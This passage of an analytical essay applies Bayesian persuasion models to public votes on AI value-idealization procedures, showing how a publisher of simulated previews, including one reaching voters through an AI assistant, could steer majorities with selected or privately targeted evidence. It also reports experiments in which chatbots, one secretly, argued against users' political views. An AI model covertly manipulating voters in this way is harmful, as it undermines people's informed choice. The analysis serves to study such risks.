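Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with real cases in which senders bind themselves. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. Major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before they enrolled anyone. These rules stop people from hiding results, but they also supply the commitment that the prosecutor's strategy needs. A public register of simulations would have both effects. The publisher could not hide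 a bad run, but could still register a 20-year preview and report it faithfully.

The model still applies if no publisher can tell for certain whether an output is acceptable. "Acceptable" can instead mean whatever the most informative simulation available to the publisher would show, and the publisher then chooses how much to blur that result. Under this definition, full disclosure can achieve less. When the best simulation is poor, voters would have a poor guide to the real output even if the publisher revealed everything.

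Voters could sometimes hold a publisher to its policy without seeing how it selects previews. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) assume that the receiver sees only how often each message appears. In their main example, 30% of used cars are good, buyers want at least a 50% chance of getting a good one, and the seller promises a rating that would pass 60% of the cars. An unsold good car is worth more to the seller than an unsold bad one, so she could secretly fail the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones instead. Buyers would still see a 60% pass rate. Because they foresee this, no rating can persuade them. But if the seller cared only about making sales, she would gain nothing from the swap, and buyers could believe any policy she announced.

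A publisher who only wants a yes is like the second seller. A publisher who would profit more from an unacceptable output than from an acceptable one, perhaps because the plan gives the publisher special powers, is more like the first. For either publisher, the check needs many rated cases, but a ratification vote might offer only one procedure and one preview. Voters couldn't tell from a single favourable preview whether the publisher's policy produced favourable previews 60% of the time or always.

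For publishers with no commitment, *p*/*t* is still the upper limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can't gain more in any other communication game than in theirs. Some publishers can still reach that limit. Arieli and Stewart (2025) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* for senders who can hide unfavourable results.

### When the voter's prior is wrong

So far, the voter's prior has matched the true frequency of acceptable outputs. The judge may have seen enough defendants to know that 30% are guilty, but nobody has seen enough value-idealization procedures to know how often their outputs are acceptable.

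Suppose the voter's prior is 0.3 and her threshold is 0.5, but only 10% of procedures like this one have acceptable outputs. A policy that passes every acceptable output and 3/7 of the others still persuades her whenever the preview is favourable. She approves about 49% of the time, and 79% of her approvals are mistakes, compared with the 50% she expects. She updates correctly, but her prior is too optimistic. If it were too pessimistic, the same policy would lead to fewer mistakes than she expects. The formula therefore gives the chance of approval implied by the voter's prior, and it is a poor guide to how often she will be wrong unless that prior is well founded.

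A publisher who disagrees with the voter may also see more to gain from a preview. The rule that the average posterior equals the prior holds for the voter's own probabilities. If her prior is 0.3 and the publisher's is 0.6, the publisher expects a fully revealing preview to raise her belief to 0.6 on average. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives conditions under which a sender gains from persuasion for almost every pair of priors, even when a sender who shared the receiver's prior would gain nothing. Disagreement about an untested procedure therefore gives publishers more reason to produce previews, though sometimes the preview that helps them most will be an informative one.

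### When the publisher doesn't know the prior

The publisher's best policy leaves the voter exactly at her threshold, so overestimating her prior even slightly can make it fail. Suppose her prior is 0.3 and her threshold is 0.5, but the publisher thinks her prior is 0.35. It will then give favourable previews to 54% of unacceptable outputs, so her posterior after a favourable preview is only 0.44 and she always votes no. If the publisher instead assumes a prior of 0.25, she approves 53% of the time, compared with 60% if it had assumed the correct prior. A publisher unsure of her prior should therefore be cautious and make its previews more informative.

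Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, works out how cautious a persuader should be when he knows less than his audience. An inexperienced prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants, but unlike the judge, he doesn't know how many are guilty. If earlier prosecutors all used the strategy that wins the most convictions, half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so 20% of defendants are guilty. If they all tried to win as few convictions as possible, everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted, so 70% are guilty. The prosecutor's safest course is to assume 20% and use an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This guarantees him a conviction rate of at least 40%. If half of defendants are in fact guilty, he gets 62.5%.

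A publisher could try to do the same with polls or earlier votes, but the guarantee may not hold. Rosenthal proves that with three or more possible states of the world and two possible decisions, no policy is sure to match the past approval rate, unless that rate was 0 or 100%. Outputs would surely come in more than two kinds, since a mildly disappointing future is very different from a catastrophic one. A publisher who doesn't know how much voters fear each of these can't find a single worst case to plan for.

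Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, also finds that a sender hedges when preparing for the least favourable prior. A sender who faces many similar decisions can do better by learning from them. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) describes an existing method that estimates the prior and then adds a safety margin to the policy. When the sender also doesn't know how biased the receiver's updating is, the paper treats the general case as an open problem. In a single ratification vote, the publisher would have no earlier votes to learn from, but it could test its previews on small groups beforehand.

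Uncertainty about what the voter wants usually does less to weaken the publisher. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that a very small uncertainty about the receiver's preferences almost always makes only a small difference to what the sender can achieve. In their counterexample, a job candidate wants a long-term contract from a recruiter who would be almost indifferent between a long contract and a short one even if he were sure she was qualified. If he likes the short one very slightly better, no reference letter can win her the long one, and her expected payoff falls from 0.5 to less than 0.1. On a yes-or-no ballot, the equivalent is a voter who thinks the fallback is just as good as an acceptable output. She would vote yes only if she were certain of getting an acceptable output, and if she liked the fallback even slightly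 more, she would vote no whatever the preview showed. If a voter's threshold is clearly below 1, the publisher can protect itself by aiming slightly above it.

### When someone can tamper with the preview

Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sender who announces an official test but has some chance of replacing its result with any message she likes. The receiver knows how likely this is but can't tell whether it has happened. The model could describe a simulation institute that usually resists pressure from its sponsor.

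In a yes-or-no vote, the sponsor will replace every unfavourable preview it can, so the official test must be stricter to compensate. The voter with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.75 accepts a favourable preview as long as no more than 14% of unacceptable outputs get one. With a 10% chance of tampering, the official test can pass only about 5% of unacceptable outputs, because tampering adds most of the rest. The voter gets the same information as before and still approves 40% of the time.

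Once the chance of tampering rises above 14%, the voter stops believing favourable previews, even if the official test is perfect, and the chance of approval drops from 40% to 0. The third column of the table therefore also gives the highest chance of tampering that each voter will tolerate. The most cautious voter in the table, whose threshold is 0.9, tolerates slightly less than 5%. Selection can mislead her least, but even a small doubt about the institute's independence makes her reject every procedure, including the 30% whose outputs she would have wanted.

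Such collapses rarely start at full credibility. Lipnowski and colleagues show that, except in unusual cases, a very small chance of tampering lowers the sender's payoff very little. They also find that some mistrust can help the receiver if there are more than two options. In their example, a government uses a central bank's report to attract investment from a firm, which can invest a lot, a little or nothing. If the bank is fully independent, the government chooses a report that gives the firm an expected profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. With a one-in-three chance of tampering, the government has to choose a more revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

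On a yes-or-no ballot, mistrust can't help the voter by making the publisher reveal more bad news, because its unfavourable previews already show that the output is unacceptable. But if voters could also approve a limited trial, the publisher might make its bad news vaguer to win a trial instead of a rejection. A moderate risk of tampering could then force the publisher to reveal more.

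## How far can one public preview steer a majority vote?

A voter who decides alone is, on average, no worse off with a selected preview than with none. Voters in an election lack that protection because other people can outvote them. In some cases, a publisher can use a single public preview to guarantee approval of a procedure that nobody would have voted for without the preview, and leave every voter worse off.

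### When voters differ only in caution

In the simplest case, voters agree about which outputs are acceptable and differ only in their thresholds for voting yes. Suppose three voters share a prior of 0.3, have thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and need two yes votes for approval. A preview that persuades the voter at 0.5 also persuades the voter at 0.4, so the publisher can ignore the voter at 0.9. The publisher's best chance of approval is *p*/*t*, where *p* is the prior and *t* is the threshold of the voter at 0.5, which gives 60%. If approval takes *k* votes, *t* is the *k*-th lowest threshold. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds that public evidence always gets the sender the best result available in committees of this kind.

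The voter with a threshold of 0.9 does worst because the publisher ignores them. Suppose each voter gains 1 from an acceptable output, compared with the fallback. Their thresholds then imply that they lose 2/3, 1 and 9 from an unacceptable one. Under the publisher's policy, the majority approves an acceptable output 30% of the time and an unacceptable one another 30%, so the three voters average +0.1, 0 and −2.4. With full disclosure, each would average +0.3.

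### A preview that wins every time

Voters may also want different outputs. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example that can be applied to a vote on the Long Assembly. Suppose its output will be one of three equally likely plans, each built around the values of a different voter. That voter gains 1.1 compared with the fallback, and the other two each lose 1. Approval takes two yes votes.

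| Voter | Plan a | Plan b | Plan c | Average with no preview | Average if the preview rules out c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.05 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.05 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 | −0.3 | −1 |

Without a preview, each voter expects a payoff of (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3, so all three vote no. The procedure would also fail if the publisher revealed the whole plan, because the two losers would outvote the winner.

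The publisher can still get it approved every time by truthfully ruling out one plan. If the simulation produces plan a, the publisher tosses a coin to decide whether to announce "not b" or "not c". When voters hear "not c", they consider a and b equally likely. A and B each expect (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05 and vote yes, while C votes no. Likewise, B and C vote yes after "not a", and A and C vote yes after "not b".

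Each voter has a two-thirds chance of being in the majority, with an expected gain of 0.05, and a one-third chance of being left out and losing 1. The average is 2/3 × 0.05 − 1/3 × 1 = −0.3, the same as if they had approved the procedure blind. Whichever plan they approve, two of the three voters would have rejected it if they had known what it was.

Each voter reasons soundly. After hearing "not c", A is right to vote yes, because she expects to gain 0.05. But her vote helps to impose a loss of 1 on C, and after "not a" the votes of B and C impose the same loss on her. All three would be better off if they could agree beforehand to vote no whatever the preview showed, but once the preview was out, two of them would want to break the agreement.

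Bayes' rule still holds, since each voter's average belief in each plan stays at one third. But the publisher no longer has to lose some of the time, as it would with a single voter, because each preview is bad news for only one of the three voters. If A decided alone, her threshold would be 1/2.1, or about 0.48, and the publisher could win her approval at most 70% of the time, whereas it wins the majority vote 100% of the time.

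The publisher also has less need to commit to a policy, because it has no losing result to hide. But voters must believe that it chooses evenly between the two true announcements. If it always said "not c" for plan a, "not a" for plan b and "not b" for plan c, each announcement would reveal the plan. Both members of a coalition will vote yes only if each thinks the chance of getting their own plan is between about 48% and 52%.

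Bostrom worried that a preview would show at least one of two opposed groups that it was going to lose. In this example, the preview does show one group that it will lose, but it keeps two others hopeful, which is enough to win the vote.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If the winner gained 0.9 instead of 1.1, A and B would each need a better than even chance of getting their own plan, which they can't both have. No preview could then win two votes, and the publisher's chance of approval would drop from 100% to 0%. With five voters and a single winner, at least three would have to stay hopeful enough to vote yes. They can't all have more than a one-in-three chance of winning, so the winner's gain would have to be at least twice a loser's loss. A publisher therefore needs outputs that give the winners large gains or that please several groups at once.

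### News for everyone, then news for a coalition

Alonso and Câmara's general model allows any number of voters, any finite number of possible outputs and any voting rule. They call the set of beliefs at which at least *k* voters vote yes the "win set". With one voter, merging two favourable previews into a vaguer announcement gives another favourable one, but under majority rule the merged announcement can lose. For example, "not a", "not b" and "not c" each win a majority, but a voter who knew only that the publisher had made one of these announcements would again assign each plan a probability of one third and vote no.

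The best policy uses this gap in two stages. The publisher first sorts outputs into groups that all voters regard as good or bad news. The good news may not be enough to win a majority, so the publisher then adds details that appeal to different voters, and each version wins a different coalition. The publisher can combine both stages in one published preview, and the number of different previews it needs is never greater than the number of possible outputs.

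The second stage can work even when all voters would agree if they knew the output. *On-Line Appendix* (Alonso and Câmara, 2019) gives payoffs for three such voters, A, B and C. A good output (20% probability) gives each of them a payoff of 1. A disappointing output (10%) gives them −0.5, −1.5 and −0.8 respectively, and a terrible one (70%) gives them −6, −2 and −3. All three would approve only a good output, but A loses the most from a terrible output and B loses the most from a disappointing one.

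Suppose two yes votes are enough. In 1,000 such situations, the publisher's first stage puts all 200 good outputs, all 100 disappointing ones and 40 of the 700 terrible ones into a favourable group. Every voter is glad to learn that the output is in this group, but if they learned nothing else, only C would vote yes. Over the 340 outputs, A's total would be 200 − 50 − 240 = −90 and B's would be 200 − 150 − 80 = −30. C's would be 200 − 80 − 120 = 0, and in this model indifferent voters vote yes.

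In the second stage, the publisher divides the 340 outputs between two favourable previews:

| | Good outputs | Disappointing outputs | Terrible outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview that wins B and C | 145 | 50 | 35 | Approved |
| Preview that wins A and C | 55 | 50 | 5 | Approved |
| Unfavourable preview | 0 | 0 | 660 | Rejected |

The preview aimed at A almost rules out a terrible output, so A accepts a high risk of disappointment. The preview aimed at B makes disappointment less likely but leaves more risk of a terrible output, which B fears less than A does. After either preview, C is indifferent and two voters say yes, so the publisher wins 34% of the time.

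Over all 1,000 situations, A averages −0.09, B −0.03 and C 0. With full disclosure, all three would average +0.2. They would always agree if they knew the output, but the previews leave them uncertain about exactly the risks they weigh differently.

If the same procedure required all three votes, the publisher's best chance of approval would fall only slightly, to 32.5%. The publisher would have to satisfy A and B with the same preview, so it could include only 25 terrible outputs instead of 40. A and B would average 0, and C would average +0.045.

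### Who gains and who loses

Alonso and Câmara prove that this pattern is general. If approval needs *k* votes, and *k* is fewer than all the voters, then at most *k* − 1 voters gain from the preview policy that is best for the publisher, compared with no preview. With 1,001 voters and majority rule, at most 500 can gain, and at least 501 gain nothing or lose.

The reason is that the publisher wants to win approval as often as possible. If 501 voters gained, the publisher could mix a few more bad outputs into its favourable previews and still keep all 501 votes. It would then win more often, so its original policy could not have been the best one.

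Voters do worse if the best policy has to aim different favourable previews at different coalitions. At least *n* − *k* + 1 voters then strictly lose, which is a majority under majority rule. In the example with three plans, all three voters lose.

Under unanimity, nobody loses on average compared with having no preview, because each voter can block any approval she expects to harm her. Alonso and Câmara therefore consider stricter voting rules as a remedy. But unanimity does not guarantee anyone a gain. In the example with three plans, no preview could win all three votes, so everyone would get the fallback.

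These results assume that the publisher cares only about approval and knows how each voter values each output. They also assume that voters start with the same beliefs, have no private information and all see the same preview. A real publisher would know much less about voters' preferences. Because the margins in both examples are small, a publisher that misjudged how much A feared a terrible output could lose every vote that depended on her.

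Disagreement among voters can also make the publisher's task harder. The appendix describes six voters who all want the same output but split into two groups of three over which of the other outputs is worse. The groups differ so much that the best preview for winning over any member of one group wins over nobody in the other. Since neither group is a majority, the publisher does no better when it needs four votes than when it needs all six.

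*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) finds a stronger limit for elections on a left-right scale. Voters know the status quo but are unsure about a challenger's policy. Voters whose favorite policy is the status quo reject any challenger who might depart from it, and information that persuades voters on the left never persuades voters on the right. If the median voter's favorite policy is the status quo, neither side has a majority alone, so the challenger cannot win with any public message. Under majority rule, this is the only case in which the challenger has no chance.

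That limit might protect a ratification vote if voters mainly disagreed about how far an AI should change society in one direction or the other. It would protect the vote less if they cared about many separate issues, because a publisher could then use a preview to bring together different majorities. A value-idealization procedure could affect religion, family life, inequality, animals and digital minds, so a publisher has many ways to divide the electorate.

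### Choosing which procedure to preview

Alonso and Câmara leave votes with more than two options for future work. A small example, not from their paper, suggests what a publisher could do in such a vote.

Suppose voters can choose procedure X, procedure Y or the status quo. They all have the same preferences, so the voting rule doesn't matter. Each procedure is independently worth +1 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise, and the status quo is worth 0. Without a preview, each procedure has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so voters keep the status quo.

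A publisher who wants X previews only X. By the formula for a single voter, it can get a favourable preview 80% of the time (0.4/0.5) by passing every acceptable output and two-thirds of the unacceptable ones. After a favourable preview, X has an expected value of 0, while Y stays at −0.2. Voters are then indifferent between X and the status quo, and the publisher could make X look slightly better to be sure of winning. A publisher who wants Y can do the same by previewing only Y.

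With full disclosure of both, voters would choose an acceptable procedure whenever there was one. The chance that both are unacceptable is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they would approve a procedure 64% of the time. If they tossed a coin when both were acceptable, the results would be:

| What the publisher shows | X wins | Y wins | Status quo wins | Voters' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
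| Selected preview of X | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Full disclosure of X only | 40% | 0% | 60% | +0.4 |
| Full disclosure of X and Y | 32% | 32% | 36% | +0.64 |

In the third row, the publisher tells the whole truth about X, but Y still has no chance because nobody has seen what it would produce. If the publisher also selects the evidence about X, X's chance of winning doubles from 40% to 80%. A rule that required honest previews without saying which procedures they had to cover would therefore remove only part of the publisher's influence.

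The publisher would have even more power if the ballot offered only X and Y, with no way to reject both. A favourable preview would then only have to make X look slightly better than the unseen Y. If a favourable preview raised the probability that X was acceptable from 40% to just 41%, the publisher could produce one about 98% of the time (0.4/0.41). With full disclosure of both procedures, X would win half the time.

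A publisher that wanted a procedure approved, but didn't mind which one, could do better still. It could simulate both and announce only which was better, tossing a coin if they were equal. Voters would know that the named procedure was unacceptable only if both were, so it would have a 64% chance of being acceptable. They would approve it every time and average 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28. That is better than no preview, but 36% of the time they would approve an unacceptable procedure that they would have rejected under full disclosure.

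### An adviser who recommends one option

In that last case, voters learn how the procedures compare with each other but not how either compares with the status quo. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser in a similar position. The adviser knows the value of each option and agrees with the decision-maker about which is best but, unlike her, gets nothing if she rejects them all. The decision-maker can't check the adviser's claims, and the adviser can't commit to a policy for making recommendations.

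In their main example, a risky project is worth either 1 or 7, and a steady project is worth either 4 or 6. Each project's two values are equally likely, so the steady project has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the adviser always recommends the better project, he recommends the risky one when it is worth 7 and the steady one when the risky one is worth 1. A recommendation for the steady project therefore doesn't reveal whether it is worth 4 or 6, and its expected value stays at 5.

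If the decision-maker's outside option is worth 5.2, she would accept an honest recommendation of the risky project but reject one of the steady project. So when the risky project is worth 1 and the steady one is worth 4, the adviser recommends the risky one a third of the time. This raises the average value of the steady project in the cases where he recommends it to exactly 5.2. She then accepts a quarter of his recommendations for the steady project and all of those for the risky one. Che and colleagues call the adviser's bias "pandering".

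When the steady project is worth 4 and the risky one is worth 1, the adviser sometimes recommends the risky one, even though both sides would prefer the steady one. The decision-maker's average payoff is 5.75, compared with 6 if she always had the better project. If her outside option rises above 5.5, the adviser can't pander enough to make the steady project acceptable without making his recommendations of the risky one unacceptable, so she ignores him.

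Che and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds more generally for two options, if a recommendation becomes more encouraging when the adviser sets a higher bar for making it. When the outside option is poor, the adviser recommends honestly. As the outside option improves, he increasingly favours the option that would look better if he recommended honestly, even if its average value is lower. Once the outside option is good enough, the decision-maker ignores his recommendations. A similar result holds for more than two options under stronger conditions.

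Under the same conditions, Che and colleagues' adviser never gains by hiding an available option, because he wants the best of the options to win. Another good option helps him, and his recommendation is more convincing when the option he recommends beats it. A publisher who specifically wants X, however, gains by leaving Y without a preview.

Che and colleagues also prove that whenever the adviser's recommendations have some influence, the decision-maker does at least as well by letting him choose as by listening to him, and strictly better if he panders. In the example with an outside option of 5.2, delegating would raise her average payoff from 5.75 to 6. In a ratification vote, however, delegating would mean giving the decision to the people the vote is supposed to restrain. The result also depends on the adviser ranking the procedures as voters do, and Che and colleagues note that full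 delegation becomes less attractive when he doesn't.

Their theorem does not apply directly to a publisher who can bind itself to a preview policy or whose evidence voters can check. It fits better when a developer says "we simulated several procedures and recommend this one" and releases no supporting evidence. Even a developer who sincerely wanted the best procedure might then recommend one that voters were more likely to accept, especially if voters thought they could safely reject every procedure.

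## What changes when different voters see different previews?

So far, every voter has seen the same preview. A publisher who reaches voters through a news feed or an AI assistant could instead show each voter a different one. Economists call this private persuasion. Suppose each voter receives one simulated person's life story, copied exactly from the simulation. A simulation of a plan for the whole world will probably include both contented and miserable lives, so the publisher can send any voter either kind without inventing anything. As before, voters know the publisher's policy, but each sees only her own preview.

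### Misleading only as many voters as it takes

Private previews help the publisher even when all voters want the same thing. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives an example about nine customers that applies equally to nine voters. Each voter has a prior of 1/3 and votes yes if her posterior is at least 1/2. Approval takes five votes.

In 90 such situations, 30 outputs would be acceptable and 60 unacceptable. With a public preview, the publisher can show good news for all 30 acceptable outputs and 30 of the unacceptable ones, so it wins 60 times out of 90.

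With private previews, the publisher can still show each voter a contented story for at most 30 of the unacceptable outputs, because with more she would stop believing such stories. But the publisher needs to mislead only five of the nine voters on each output. Nine voters with 30 misleading stories each make 270 stories, enough to get 54 unacceptable outputs approved. Adding the 30 acceptable outputs gives the publisher 84 wins out of 90, or 93%. In each of the 54 mistaken approvals, the other four voters receive miserable stories and know that the output is unacceptable, but the five misled voters outvote them.

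If *n* voters each have a prior of *p* and a threshold of 1/2, and approval takes *k* votes, private previews raise the publisher's best chance of winning from 2*p* to *p*(*n* + *k*)/*k*. In a large electorate under majority rule, that chance is nearly 3*p*, so a prior of 0.3 gives the publisher about a 90% chance, compared with 60% for a public preview. If the prior is clearly above one third, the publisher can win every time.

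### An election that no public preview can win

The difference can be larger when voters want different things. In *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, Castiglioni and Gatti (2020) describe seven voters who face three equally likely outcomes. Here, the outcomes can be three plans that a procedure might produce. Approval takes four votes, and the table shows what each voter gains or loses compared with the fallback.

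| Voters | Plan a | Plan b | Plan c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 5 and 6 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Voter 7 always votes yes. Each other voter votes yes only if the chance of her own plan is at least 2/3. A public preview gives everyone the same beliefs, and two plans can't both have a 2/3 chance, so the preview can persuade only one pair to vote yes. With Voter 7, that makes at most three yes votes, so the procedure always fails.

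With private previews, the publisher can win every time. If the simulation produces plan a, the publisher sends favourable previews to voters 1, 2 and 7, and to one of the other four chosen at random. It does the same for the other plans. In 12 situations, voter 1 receives a favourable preview all four times that her own plan comes up, and two of the eight times that another plan does. After a favourable preview, the chance of her plan is therefore 4/6, exactly what she needs to vote yes. The same is true of voters 2 to 6, so there are always four yes votes.

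The first six voters lose an average of 0.5 each, because the procedure always passes and produces the wrong plan for them two times out of three. Each time, one voter helps approve a plan she would have rejected if she had known what it was.

### Finding the best policy

A publisher can compute the best private policy efficiently. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) proved in *Persuading Voters: It's Easy to Whisper, It's Hard to Speak Loud* that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of voters, options and possible outputs. Most of the calculation is working out how often each voter should get a favourable preview of each output.

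For public previews, they proved that no fast method can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best chance of winning in every election, unless P = NP (unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve). The publisher of a public preview has to find one set of beliefs that satisfies enough voters at once, and with 1,001 voters there are more than 10²⁹⁹ possible bare majorities. In the proof, they construct elections in which finding any public preview that could win would also solve a known hard puzzle about overlapping sets. Castiglioni and Gatti find the same difficulty when the publisher can vary its preview only by electoral district.

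This gives voters less protection than it may seem to. The proof rules out a fast method that works for every electorate, but a publisher has only one electorate to persuade, and its voters may fall into a few simple groups. The problem also gets easier if the publisher accepts a nearly optimal policy and can count on voters who narrowly prefer no to vote yes anyway. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives a method for that case. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but it is still much faster than checking every coalition. The paper also cites an earlier result that, outside special cases, the best public policy is easy to compute when the number of possible outputs is fixed. That number would be three for a publisher who sorted outputs into good, disappointing and terrible ones.

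A lot of computing power therefore adds little to private persuasion, where the calculation is already easy, and may not be enough for the hardest public cases. Both results assume that the publisher knows what every voter would gain or lose from every output. Computing power might help more with estimating these gains and losses by simulating the voters, but Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens often differed widely from real ones.

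### Voters who ask what a tie would mean

The voters in these examples vote as their own previews suggest, which economists call sincere voting. A strategic voter reasons that her ballot matters only if the others are evenly split, so she asks what would probably be true in that case.

By this reasoning, the policy fails in the nine-voter example. When the output is acceptable, all nine voters receive contented stories, so the other eight would approve it without any one voter's support. A voter with a contented story is decisive only when exactly four others have one too, which happens only when the output is unacceptable, so she should vote no. The seven-voter policy still works because exactly four voters always vote yes, and each of their votes is decisive.

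A publisher can also exploit strategic voters. Suppose it almost always sends contented stories to all nine voters, whatever the output, but on rare occasions when the output is acceptable, it sends them to only five. A voter with a contented story is then decisive only if the output is acceptable, so she votes yes, even though the story gives her almost no information. The publisher wins every time, whereas with sincere voters the same policy would always fail, because a contented story would barely change their beliefs. Policies of this kind work because a voter belongs to several possible winning coalitions and can't tell which one has formed, as Chan, Li and Wang (2015) put it in a related model.

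That policy requires the publisher to know how many voters it must persuade. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2025) shows that a manipulator does not need this knowledge in a large election, even if voters have some information of their own. In the paper's basic model, some people always vote yes and some always vote no, but neither group is expected to be a majority. If the remaining voters knew whether an output was acceptable, they would all approve an acceptable one and reject an unacceptable one, though their thresholds differ. Each voter also has weak, independent evidence.

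Without a manipulator, a large election of strategic voters almost always reaches the result it would reach if everyone knew the truth. This is a version of the Condorcet jury theorem. A public preview therefore can't change the result, because voters' own evidence still decides the election unless the preview is conclusive. This doesn't apply to the public-preview examples in the previous section, where voters had no evidence of their own.

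Private previews can overcome that evidence if the publisher coordinates them. Heese and Lauermann prove that for any result the publisher wants, there is an equilibrium that produces it with probability close to 1. An equilibrium is a pattern of voting in which nobody would do better by voting differently, given how the others vote. The publisher could even get every acceptable output rejected and every unacceptable one approved.

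To do this in an election with 2,001 voters, the publisher sends everyone an accurate preview 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of the time, almost everyone gets an uninformative preview, and each voter has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleading one.

A voter who receives a favourable preview can be almost certain that the output is acceptable. But her vote matters only if the others tie, so she considers what a tie would imply. If everyone had received the same accurate preview, the vote would probably be a landslide. A tie is much more likely if most people received useless previews and had to rely on their own evidence, and in that case her favourable preview must be one of the few that point the wrong way. So she votes no, as do most of the others with favourable previews, and they reject an acceptable output by a wide margin. That landslide makes a tie after accurate previews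 even less likely, which supports her reasoning. As the electorate grows, the evidence from an imagined tie strengthens exponentially and soon outweighs the evidence from the preview.

The publisher doesn't need to know the voters' thresholds, their prior or the quality of their evidence. The same policy works under supermajority rules, as long as the people who always vote the same way don't decide the result. It also requires very little commitment from the publisher, who would choose to send the accurate previews anyway. The model doesn't require messages to be verifiable, but an unusually happy or unhappy life from a real simulation could serve as a misleading preview.

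Whether this manipulation succeeds depends on how people vote. Heese and Lauermann prove that the same previews also allow an equilibrium in which voters get the result they would choose if they knew the truth. They argue that the manipulated equilibrium is simpler and more robust, but their theorem doesn't show that voters would end up in it. If everyone voted sincerely, the policy that reverses the result would backfire, because it gives voters accurate information 99.9% of the time.

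The method can work even when the electorate is small or some voters are sincere rather than strategic. In one calculation, a publisher who always wants the same result gets it 93% of the time with only 11 voters. In another, manipulation succeeds almost every time with 199 voters, 40% of whom are sincere. Still, it seems unlikely that most people in a national vote would reject a procedure because they had received good news about it. The theorem is better evidence that a large, partly informed electorate isn't automatically safe than that a publisher could reverse a real vote.

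### When voters compare previews

Voters can defend against private persuasion by talking to each other. In the nine-voter example, the publisher sends miserable stories only when the output is unacceptable, so one genuine miserable story posted where everyone could read it would defeat the proposal. A publisher who expected all voters to share everything could do no better than with a public preview. In the seven-voter example, the publisher's chance of winning would fall from 100% to 0%.

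Partial sharing is less reliable. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi work out the publisher's best chance in the nine-voter example when sincere voters see each other's previews:

| Who shares previews | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 93% |
| Four separate pairs, with one voter alone | 89% |
| Everyone in a circle, each with two neighbours | 93% |
| Everyone with everyone | 67% |

Sharing in pairs weakens the publisher, but sharing in a circle does not. The circle has more than twice as many connections, yet the publisher can do as well as if voters never talked. Two voters who share only with each other see the same information and vote the same way, so the publisher can't mislead one without misleading the other. In a circle, each voter sees a different set of three previews, and the publisher can choose combinations that lead neighbours to different conclusions. Kerman and colleagues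 cite an earlier proof that the publisher can do this in any network where nobody sees everything that another person sees.

These results assume that the publisher knows exactly who talks to whom. A social media company might know a lot about this, but it would miss many private conversations, and a single mistake could let a voter see a preview that revealed the policy. The models also assume that voters share their previews honestly. Heese and Lauermann point out that people who disagree may have reasons not to. In the seven-voter example, voter 7 gains from every plan and so would benefit from not sharing their preview.

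### Tailored arguments and tailored facts

Experiments have mostly found that personalisation makes AI persuasion only slightly more effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others using these and details such as age and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

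Other results are mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which messages personalised by ChatGPT influenced people more than generic ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but that other large studies found personalisation had little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

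An assistant may also have few chances to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single open conversation with a persuasive chatbot moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Four in ten users of the secretly persuasive version never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. Users of that version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

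If an assistant openly offered voters a preview before a ratification vote, the effect might be closer to that of the open conversation, especially if the voters had asked for it. But few people have firm views on universal basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

None of these experiments tests private persuasion as the models describe it. The experiments on personalisation tested whether an AI could argue better for a position if it knew more about the listener. Velez and colleagues compared secret persuasion in everyday use with a single open attempt. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI models could choose different facts for different people, but the participants were discussing public issues and could look for other information. A publisher of previews would decide which facts each voter could see about an otherwise unknown future, and could coordinate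 those choices across the electorate.

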